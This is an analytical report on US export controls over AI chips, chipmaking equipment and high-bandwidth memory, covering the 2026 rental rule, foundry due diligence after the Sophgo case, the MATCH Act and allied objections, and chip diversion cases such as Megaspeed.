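The section applies to chips under 3A090 other than memory, to computers under 4A090, and to related items, software and technology. Coverage depends on where the customer is headquartered, not where the data centre is, so a data centre in Osaka with Chinese customers is covered. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead describes the restrictions as covering data centres in countries under US arms embargoes.

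A seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing to such customers. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it if someone deliberately avoids finding out. Sellers therefore have to ask data centres about their customers and keep the answers. BIS expects "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership and control. This leaves much of the enforcement to companies that earn money from the sale, and McGuire thinks the Megaspeed affair illustrated that risk.

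The headquarters test applies to the customer and its ultimate parent, as the rules on owning chips already do. A company that Chinese engineers founded in Singapore does not count as Chinese if its headquarters are really there and it has no Chinese parent company. Indirect access also counts, so an operator cannot get around the rule by renting to a local reseller that serves a Chinese company.

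Computing counts as "significant" above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the chips' combined TPP. That equals about 758 H100s or about 222 B300s, which are faster chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation with a TPP of 54,000 each. The B300s would fill roughly three racks.

The B300's figure comes from its speed on 4-bit numbers. At 16 bits, which developers still use for much of training, it performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second, about 2.3 times the H100's speed. A customer reaches the rule's limit with either 222 B300s or 758 H100s, but the B300s provide about a third less 16-bit speed in total, so the older H100s are the better choice under the rule for anyone training at 16 bits.

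The limit is low by the standards of leading AI companies, but it still allows some training. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on its H800s to train V3. This would take about five months on 758 chips of the same speed, compared with less than two on the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek had. A patient company could therefore train a model of late-2024 quality without anyone applying for a licence, but not a model that needs a hundred times as much computing.

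Operators must add up computing across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A Japanese operator with 200 B300s in Osaka serving a Chinese company, or 10.8 million TPP, is under the limit. If another 100 in Tokyo serve the same customer and the two sites work as one, the total is 16.2 million and the chips need a licence. Large cloud companies routinely connect their sites, so a broad reading of the term could cover a whole network. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and says industry should comment on the threshold and the method of adding up.

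A narrow reading, under which the limit applies to each unconnected data centre, would have the opposite weakness, because a Chinese company could rent just under 758 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. It would struggle to train one model on chips so far apart, but it could run a finished model on all of them, because separate copies can answer separate users. The limit is therefore better suited to stopping large training runs than to restricting the use of finished models, although BIS gives both as reasons for the rule.

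The control continues after the sale. The regulations treat a new end use within a foreign country as a transfer, so an operator that bought its chips for Japanese customers and later signs a large Chinese one needs a licence for the change, even if it took no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made machine does not remove the control either, because the usual "de minimis" allowance for foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content does not apply.

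The section appears not to cover chips that have never left the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and BIS presents it as a rule for overseas data centres. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Texas data centre without any such export or transfer. The House bill could have helped here because it dealt with access to the chips.

Data centres that already provided significant computing to Chinese companies before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The stated consequence for those that do not is "future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily take back chips already running in Malaysia, but it can stop the operator from getting the next generation, without which an AI data centre soon loses its customers.

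BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies when a Chinese company wants to own chips in the same country. So far the rule has only required permission for China to rent large quantities, though McGuire writes that it "prohibited" such rentals. If BIS approves most applications, the rule's main effect will be to give Washington information about who rents what.

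### The arguments over the rental rule

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of the old ones. If a Chinese company may not have ten thousand H100s shipped to its own building abroad, it makes little sense to let the company use them in the building next door. BIS also says in its press release that advances in cloud computing have made remote use increasingly practical, so a once small gap has grown. The exemption for recommendation systems will be awkward to check, because an operator relying on it has to know what its customer is running, and the chips used to rank videos can also train language models.

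Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Johnson reports that the 132-page text took effect without prior public comment. Companies can send objections until 19 January 2027, but they must already comply. Advance notice would have invited the stockpiling that BIS has tried to prevent since 2022, but without it operators could not question the definition of linked data centres before it took effect.

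The bitterest dispute may be over data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access before this rule. Morrison Foerster says that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about their legal status, while Wiley says that US controls did not then bar such access. This matters to operators because BIS can still punish breaches of an old rule after writing a new one. Some earlier deployments probably did break the old rules, for instance where the data centre's owner was secretly Chinese or the seller knew of a military use. An operator that did not hide its ownership and served ordinary commercial customers has a much stronger case, since BIS had twice told the industry that renting was not an export.

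Microsoft's argument against the tiers also applies to cloud computing. Chinese customers who cannot rent American chips will rent Chinese ones when they can get them, and their fees will help pay for Huawei's next generation of chips. Whether the benefit to Huawei outweighs the computing these customers lose depends on how many chips Huawei can make. As long as its output is small, a Chinese customer turned away in Malaysia has few alternatives.

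### How Huawei got dies from TSMC

Huawei has been unable to order advanced chips openly from TSMC since 2020, when the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to chips made for the company. Huawei still got them through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency-equipment maker Bitmain. Sophgo ordered a 7 nm processor die, which TSMC made. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found one of these dies in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

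SemiAnalysis puts the number of dies at about 2.9 million. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, earlier reported more than two million, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote of "millions", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* (2026). Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million would make nearly 1.5 million chips before losses in packaging, about as many as Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026.

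TSMC may have made so many Ascend dies without recognising them because a foundry works from a file describing shapes to print. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledges that contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse that file, and that performance is hard to work out from it even when analysis is allowed. Since 2023 BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC's first 7 nm process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so an Ascend die of 665 square millimetres would have around 60 billion. But Huawei added the memory later, in a package that TSMC did not make. Still, it was odd for a little-known company to order dies of that size by the million, and asking more questions would probably have helped.

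### The foundry due diligence rule

On 16 January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or a packaging company exports a logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors, BIS now presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The customer's word is no longer enough. The rule allowed three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is "approved" or "authorised". BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple, MediaTek and Sony. Authorised designers come from Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agree to reports on their orders.
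- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company does the same. BIS initially listed 24, among them ASE, Amkor and Samsung.

The limit stays at 30 billion transistors for packages with high-bandwidth memory, and rises on a schedule from 2027 only for packages without it. BIS defined a die's transistor count as its area multiplied by the transistor density the process can achieve, so nobody has to examine the customer's design. The foundry knows its own process and can measure the die, and the packaging company knows how many dies the package contains. On TSMC's first 7 nm process, 30 billion transistors take up about 330 square millimetres, half the area of an Ascend die.

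The limit allowed ordinary products. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, said its 2025 XRING O1 processor, a 3 nm chip, had 19 billion transistors. A Chinese company cannot become an approved or authorised designer, but TSMC could still make such a chip if TSMC or an approved company packaged it.

Foundries also had to send BIS quarterly reports on authorised designers, with product names and quantities, and fill in a questionnaire about each designer. Warning signs include a freight company listed as the final destination and a customer who seems to be paying too much. Designers from allied countries were authorised automatically until 13 April 2026. After that they had to apply for approval, and an application kept them authorised for only 180 days.

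The rule relied on the worldwide licence requirement that the AI Diffusion Rule had introduced a day earlier. Presuming that a die falls under 3A090.a has little effect if sending a 3A090.a chip to the destination country does not require a licence. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it became unclear whether TSMC needed a licence to send bare dies to an unapproved designer in Singapore. Moolenaar complained of this ambiguity in August 2026 and asked the government to enforce the checks. McGuire also writes that the checks "were not being fully enforced".

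### What the 2026 rule narrowed

The November rule fixes part of this by requiring licences for Singapore and the other four countries. It also leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised and is located, or has its ultimate parent, in a country that needs a licence for advanced chips. A Chinese designer could overcome the presumption only through packaging and transistor counts, so it stands to lose those routes. BIS says it wants to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries.

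Within days, TSMC had reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). Because the presumption starts at 16 nm, a technology about ten years old, the pause threatened chips for phones, televisions and cars. Few of these chips could help train an AI model. A foundry that risks a large fine will stop shipping before consulting its lawyers, so some of this disruption may pass once companies have their licences or BIS clarifies the text.

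The Sophgo case does not by itself justify the change. An Ascend die has about twice as many transistors as the 2025 rule allowed, so TSMC could not have given the required attestation, and enforcing that rule would have been enough. But a smaller AI chip could have passed the transistor count. A design with 29 billion transistors that was as efficient as the H100, which has 80 billion, would have a TPP of about 5,700, enough to fall under 3A090.a. BIS wrote in 2025 that a chip below the limit was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. That was true of the chips people usually ordered, but a determined designer could make an advanced AI chip that stayed below the limit. A test that measured arithmetic units would distinguish advanced AI chips from other chips much better, but the foundry would have to read the design.

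## Restricting chipmaking machines and memory, and bringing allies in

Huawei can no longer use TSMC, so it depends on what SMIC can make, and SMIC depends on machines from a few foreign companies. ASML dominates lithography. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan make much of the other advanced equipment. Controls on machines take longer to work than controls on chips, because a factory can keep using a machine for decades.

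### How DUV machines make 7 nm chips

Light spreads as it passes through a lens, which limits how close together a machine can print two lines:

Smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, and the half-pitch is half of that. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. The factor k₁ depends on the engineers' skill, but for a single exposure it cannot go below 0.25.

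The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, use 193 nm light and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. The formula gives a limit of about 36 nm for these machines, and ASML specifies 38 nm, which means lines 76 nm apart. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. ASML's standard EUV machine has an NA of 0.33 and prints lines about 26 nm apart.

The closest wires in TSMC's 7 nm process are 40 nm apart, and those in its 5 nm process are about 28 nm apart. An immersion machine cannot print either in one exposure, so a factory without EUV has to print the pattern in stages, which engineers call multipatterning. The simplest method splits the pattern between two masks (the stencils that carry it). The factory prints and etches every second line, then prints and etches the lines in between. The second exposure has to land within a few nanometres of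 its target, or some wires will touch.

A second method avoids most of that alignment problem. The factory prints lines 76 nm apart, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line. It then removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls for each one and halving the pitch to 38 nm. Repeating the process brings the pitch down to 19 nm, which is finer than a 5 nm-class chip needs. But this method produces only long parallel lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into a circuit, and those cuts must again be precisely aligned.

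TSMC made its first 7 nm chips in 2018 using multiple patterning without EUV, so SMIC's method has worked before. But Intel's 10 nm process, which used up to six patterning steps on some layers, reached volume production years late. SMIC's best process has a transistor density between those of TSMC's first 7 nm process and TSMC's 5 nm process.

ASML, which sells both kinds of machine, estimated in the mid-2010s that the critical layers of a 7 nm chip would take 34 lithography steps with immersion and nine with EUV. An immersion machine of the type China buys can expose about 275 wafers an hour, against 160 for an EUV machine from 2021. Dividing by the number of steps gives about eight finished wafers an hour for the immersion machine and 18 for the EUV machine. A factory using immersion therefore needs more than twice as many machines as one using EUV for the same output.

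The extra steps also lower yield. If each of the 25 spoiled 1% of the dies, 22% would be lost on top of the usual defects. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for 5 nm and 7 nm production and had less than a third of TSMC's yield. A government that wants the chips badly enough can pay the higher price, but faulty dies still reduce the number of AI chips it gets from each wafer.

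### Etching, deposition, inspection and repair

Multipatterning shifts much of the work from lithography to other machines. Each round of thin walls needs a deposition tool to lay down the film and an etching tool to cut it back. Inspection tools also have to check the alignment more often. ASML estimated that 7 nm production would take about 60 alignment measurements with immersion lithography and 12 with EUV. A country without EUV therefore needs more of these tools, so controls on them make it harder to manage without EUV.

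China's ability to replace foreign chipmaking machines varies by type. Its etching and deposition tools are good enough or nearly good enough for advanced chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, though they may be slower and Chinese companies might struggle to build enough of them. Inspection tools are harder for Chinese suppliers to make, and their immersion lithography machines cannot yet replace ASML's in volume.

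All these machines need constant maintenance because lasers wear out, parts break and alignment drifts. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to replace parts and recalibrate machines. In October 2022 BIS barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and US toolmakers withdrew engineers from affected factories within days. ChinaTalk says Applied Materials, Lam and KLA still cannot service tools there, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can.

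Estimates differ on how quickly China's advanced factories would fail if ASML's engineers also left. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports tighter controls, thinks Huawei's existing machines could become obsolete within a few years. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk expect machines to stop within one year. ChinaTalk doubts that, because the engineers who service these machines in China are mostly Chinese and hired locally, and Chinese factories could offer them higher salaries to stay. Parts are a bigger problem, because the lasers in ASML's DUV machines come from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in California, or Gigaphoton in Japan, and nobody knows whether the Chinese company RSLaser could make adequate replacements.

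SMIC was making 7 nm phone processors for Huawei in 2023, about a year after US toolmakers had to stop helping it, so it must have kept its etching, deposition and inspection tools running somehow. Lithography machines are more complex, so the same may not be true of them. Without support, they still seem more likely to lose precision gradually than to stop suddenly. This would hurt 7 nm production first, because multipatterning depends on precise alignment. A machine too inaccurate for that could still make older chips for cars.

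### Everywhere in China or only at certain factories

Governments can require a licence to send a tool anywhere in China, or only to factories that make advanced chips, and BIS does both. The most advanced tools need a licence for any destination in China. Less advanced tools, and even ordinary parts, need one if they are going to a factory that makes advanced chips. In October 2022 BIS set the threshold for advanced chips at 16/14 nm for logic, with separate limits for memory.

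BIS applies the two approaches to different immersion machines according to their overlay, which measures how accurately a machine places one exposure on top of another. Since 2023 it has controlled machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or better for all of China, and those between 1.5 and 2.4 nm only for advanced factories. ASML's 1980i has an overlay of about 1.6 nm, so it is controlled only for advanced factories. Like the A800, it was a legal product close to the limit, although ASML had designed it years before the limit existed.

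Controls on individual factories can fail because the same machine can make both old and new chips. When BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, it presumed denial of export licenses only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. Immersion machines don't meet that test because factories also use them for 28 nm chips. SMIC could truthfully say it needed a machine for an older process, then later use it for a newer one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, lawmakers worry about tools bought for older plants and moved to advanced ones. In 2024, SemiAnalysis described a simpler arrangement, in which a bridge for carrying wafers joined two SMIC buildings in Shanghai that US rules treated differently.

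Very few machines would have to be diverted to supply an advanced chip factory. A factory processing 50,000 7 nm wafers a month would need 1.7 million exposures a month on its critical layers, at 34 per wafer. A machine that processes 275 wafers an hour and runs 60% of the time can provide about 119,000 a month, so about 14 machines would be enough in theory. Even if real production were three times slower, the factory would need only about 43. China is thought to have more than 300 DUV machines in use, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Some may be unsuitable, but the rest still leave plenty of room for diversion.

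A countrywide control closes this gap but also stops a lot of harmless trade. Most immersion machines in China print chips for cars, appliances and ordinary phones. Foreign toolmakers lose these sales, and every Chinese chip factory, not just the advanced ones, has a reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers. The control also does little if a Chinese company already sells an equally good machine, so it makes most sense for equipment that China cannot yet build. For now, that means lithography and perhaps inspection more than etching.

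### Buying ahead of the rules

Chinese factories bought large amounts of chipmaking equipment while they could. SEMI, the equipment industry's association, put China's spending at $28 billion in 2022, $37 billion in 2023 and just under $50 billion in 2024, when it was 42% of the world total. The House committee on China reported in 2025 that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had sold $38 billion of equipment to Chinese customers in 2024, or 39% of their combined sales.

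The timing of ASML's sales suggests that Chinese buyers were stockpiling its machines. China accounted for 8% of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2023 and 46% in the third, just as new Dutch licence requirements were taking effect. ASML attributed much of the increase to filling old orders, which is plausible because it had been short of machines for years. But the new requirements still gave Chinese buyers good reason to take delivery quickly.

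Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, IO+ reports. ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall to about 20% in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). Its chief executive says Chinese demand remains strong, however, because companies are still building factories. Because Chinese companies already have so many machines, a ban on new sales would have little effect on Huawei's output for several years, while a ban on servicing could affect it much sooner.

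### The limit on high-bandwidth memory

SMIC's dies are of limited use for AI without fast memory. On 2 December 2024 BIS announced a control on HBM, now paragraph 3A090.c, and gave sellers until 31 December to comply. Its test divides a stack's speed by its area:

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

A stack needs a licence if its bandwidth divided by its area is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS said that every type of HBM then in production exceeded this. HBM2E, the type in Huawei's Ascend 910C, delivers about 460 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or 4.2, and the newer HBM3 reaches about 7.4. An ordinary graphics memory chip delivers 64 gigabytes per second from a package of 168 square millimetres, or only 0.4, so the limit clearly separates HBM from other memory. BIS allowed an exception,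 under certain packaging conditions, for stacks below 3.3, which includes slower versions of HBM2.

Because the rule measures density rather than total bandwidth, sellers can't avoid it by offering smaller stacks. But buyers had expected restrictions for months and stocked up before the control applied. China reportedly accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had accumulated 13 million stacks by the time the control applied, mostly from Samsung. At eight stacks each, that is enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, close to the 1.5 million that Huawei could make from its TSMC dies. Huawei was therefore likely to run out of both foreign parts at about the same time, and the control began to matter more in 2026 than in 2025.

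Paragraph 3A090.c also does not cover HBM packaged with a processor, because the limits on processing performance apply to the whole package. A buyer could import packages with a weak processor and remove the memory. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that someone appeared to be doing this on a large scale, using packages that were unusually easy to take apart.

Chinese companies can also get HBM by making it themselves. Thousands of metal-filled holes connect the stacked dies in HBM, and BIS has restricted the tools that etch and fill these holes. CXMT's growing output depends partly on tools it bought earlier and partly on Chinese replacements.

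### What the allies control

BIS could restrict HBM by itself because the three companies that make nearly all of it depend on US technology. Two of them, Samsung and SK Hynix, are Korean, and South Korea had announced no matching limit. BIS has relied more on persuading allies to restrict chipmaking machines. Its December 2024 rules extended US jurisdiction to many foreign-made tools but exempted those shipped from the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries, not including South Korea or Taiwan.

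Each allied government has had to add chipmaking tools to its export controls under its own law. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states agree on which military and dual-use goods to control, works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block additions to the shared list.

| | Main legal basis | What it covers | Main difference from US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EU dual-use regulation; national order of 2023, extended in 2024 and 2025 | EUV, most immersion DUV, some deposition and inspection tools | ASML may still service machines in advanced Chinese factories |
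| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | 23 types of tool since July 2023, with later additions | Rules do not name China; Tokyo Electron may still service tools |
| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act; industrial technology protection law | Internationally agreed items; know-how for advanced memory | No HBM limit of its own when BIS acted |
| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act; National Security Act | Listed high-tech goods; process know-how at 14 nm and below | Added Huawei and SMIC to its list only in June 2025 |

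The Dutch government licensed one EUV sale to a Chinese customer in 2018, according to a Reuters report of January 2020. It let the licence lapse in 2019 under heavy US pressure, and ASML never shipped the machine. A 2023 Dutch order covered the more accurate immersion machines, and in September 2024 the government also began to require Dutch licences for the 1970i and 1980i, which had previously needed US licences for some factories. These rules required licences but did not ban sales, and China continued to receive machines. China has bought its immersion machines mainly from ASML and some from Nikon of Japan, according to Digital Today, so an agreement with only one of the two countries would leave China with a supplier.

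The differences annoy American toolmakers, who lose sales that foreign rivals can still make. Such differences also weaken the controls. If Applied Materials refuses to sell SMIC an etching tool but Tokyo Electron sells it a similar one, SMIC still gets the kind of equipment it was denied.

### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026 to remove these differences. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), its lead sponsor in the Senate, says the act is needed because Chinese companies use subsidiaries and front companies to get round controls on particular buyers, and because allies supply tools and servicing that American companies are barred from supplying.

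The original U.S. House text of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would have the government first list equipment that China cannot produce in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The list would have to include every immersion DUV machine, whatever its overlay. American diplomats would then ask allies to restrict this equipment throughout China, and to refuse exports and servicing to factories that make advanced chips or belong to certain companies. Factories in China that foreign companies already own, such as Samsung's, would be exempt from both restrictions.

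The allies would have 150 days to adopt the controls. After that, the United States would have to impose them itself on equipment from any country that had not. The bill would extend US authority to foreign machines made with US technology, those with any controlled American content, and those containing a chip presumed to have been made with American design software or tools. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip. Washington could also cut off American parts, which would be a serious threat to ASML because it relies on Cymer's lasers.

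A House committee approved an amended version 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* says the changes followed objections from allies and American technology companies, but the countrywide restriction on immersion machines remained. The table compares the original with the substitute offered in committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

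| | Original, 2 April | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies | 150 days, extendable by 90 | 240 days, extendable by 60 |
| Exports to covered factories | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Other tools singled out | Tools for HBM's vertical connections, very cold etching and cobalt deposition | None of these by name |
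| Companies | Includes Huawei, Hua Hong and their partners | No longer names Huawei or Hua Hong |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

The change to servicing may be the most important, because supporters expect the bill to weaken China's advanced factories mainly by removing ASML's engineers. The substitute's section on unilateral controls no longer requires BIS to refuse those engineers licences, so an administration that wanted a trade deal with China could approve most applications. The substitute also directs officials not to leave American companies under stricter rules than their foreign competitors, which may help explain why American toolmakers could accept it.

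Both texts of the act provide for expiry after five years, which ChinaTalk overlooked when it wrote that the act would make the controls "almost immutable". During those five years, a president could not trade away the covered controls as easily as the H20 restriction, and the United States would have to reimpose its controls within 60 days of finding that an ally had materially weakened its own.

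### The Dutch objections

The Dutch government mainly objects to Washington making the decision. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November, as quoted in Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner also wants allies to agree on controls through consultation. The Dutch government is working with Germany, France and the European Commission against the bill. If Congress passes it anyway, the Dutch plan to ask Washington not to use it, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026).

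A similar dispute arose in 1982, when President Reagan ordered the European subsidiaries of American companies to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the subsidiaries to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk considers the comparison weak because the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy supply, whereas chip tools matter mostly to a few companies, and because Washington has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese for years.

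ASML argues that the act would defeat its own purpose by speeding up China's development of competing machines, as its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October. In December the company publicly opposed the act and warned of effects across the chip industry (Boero, 2026, *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions*). John Moolenaar, one of the act's sponsors, replies that China will use ASML's machines to develop a domestic industry anyway and "ultimately push ASML and others out of the market" (quoted by IO+).

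Both sides could be right. China was funding its own lithography programme long before the bill, so continued sales would not end it. But a Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to accept an inferior local machine. A complete ban would give local toolmakers those factories as customers, and toolmakers improve by working with customers. The sponsors' case depends on the ban delaying Chinese chipmakers by more time than it saves Chinese toolmakers, and neither side has published a convincing estimate of either effect.

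IO+ estimates ASML's Chinese service revenue at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, with up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales at risk. If those sales are a fifth of ASML's revenue, servicing in China brings in only about 3%. ASML could manage without that income, but losing machine sales as well would hurt. ASML could also face penalties in China, which adopted decrees in 2026 against foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

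On 8 December 2026, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported Senator Ruben Gallego's view that the bill was too broad and might slip to 2027. Later that day a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included a version of the MATCH Act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) quotes McGuire's assessment that this version is softer than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can currently buy. As of 9 December the measure was not law, but the House could vote on the defence bill that week. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the measure.

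## Finding chips that reach China illegally

Chinese companies that cannot get enough AI chips legally can try diversion, which means moving a controlled item to a buyer, country or use that the rules do not allow. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), but did not say how many.

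### From buyer checks to the Entity List

Enforcement begins with the seller, which has to check the buyer and its owners against the Entity List and ask what the chips are for. A front company is unlikely to be on any list, so checking whether the order makes sense is more useful. In most of the alleged cases described in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), a little-known company orders far more AI chips than it has a clear use for.

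A seller can roughly test whether a buyer could run the chips it orders by checking its electricity supply. A B200 chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a buyer of 50,000 needs about 100 megawatts. A Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. But sellers lose money by making such checks, and Fortune (2026) reports that diversion has continued even though governments treat corporate compliance programmes as a complete solution.

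BIS can also inspect a buyer before granting a licence or after delivery. An officer posted abroad visits the site, compares the equipment with the shipping documents and asks who uses it. The host government has to consent, and in China the commerce ministry arranges the visits. Under a 2022 policy, BIS can put a company on a warning list if its government blocks a check for 60 days, and on the Entity List after another 60 days.

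BIS is small for this job. In the mid-2020s it had fewer than 600 employees to cover every kind of controlled goods, and it made roughly 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in 2023. One officer in Singapore covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The Singapore company Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Checking them all would take one person about 35 working weeks, assuming eight chips per server and five minutes per server.

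Trade records cover many more shipments than inspectors can visit, so analysts check them for cases where two countries' figures disagree. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but ordinary trade might too. If a Malaysian factory ships a server through Hong Kong, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong.

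Records of individual shipments are better evidence but cover much less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than 0.5% of the gap Juniewicz found. C4ADS also found government procurement records of Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips. According to Chinese loan filings that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings.

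If a pattern looks suspicious, BIS agents can demand the seller's records and hold further shipments. The Justice Department handles possible crimes, which carry a maximum sentence of 20 years. It has to prove that the accused broke the rules wilfully, and this takes time. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in a case involving $2.5 billion of servers, long after BIS had put a hold on shipments to the company that received them. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, although it also alleges that most of the servers the company ordered were diverted there. Reselling the chips is legal in China, so US prosecutors can do little about the dealers there.

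Adding a company to the Entity List requires less proof and no court approval. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, need only reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens US security or foreign policy. But a listing does not recover chips already delivered.

### Megaspeed's owners, money and suppliers

Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, rented out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. BIS lists "7Road International" as an alias of Megaspeed, and 7Road is a Chinese games company.

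In November 2023, three weeks after BIS announced that it would block chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere, a newly registered Singapore company took over ownership of Megaspeed from a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not related to Jensen Huang. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days later, according to New York Times reporting cited by McGuire.

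Megaspeed had no customers at that point and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then committed to renting its chips, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars. By November 2025 it had reportedly imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Alibaba reportedly also lent Megaspeed money, with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited the Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China.

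Renting to Alibaba was generally legal only if neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Alibaba's loan does not settle that question, because a lender is not a parent company. Evidence about who ran the business, and from where, would be more useful.

Megaspeed's main suppliers were reportedly Nvidia and Aivres, Inspur's American affiliate. US investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June. It kept receiving Nvidia chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres.

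### Whether Megaspeed smuggled chips

Megaspeed's purchases and Chinese customers are fairly well documented, but the evidence that it moved chips into China is thinner. Late in 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

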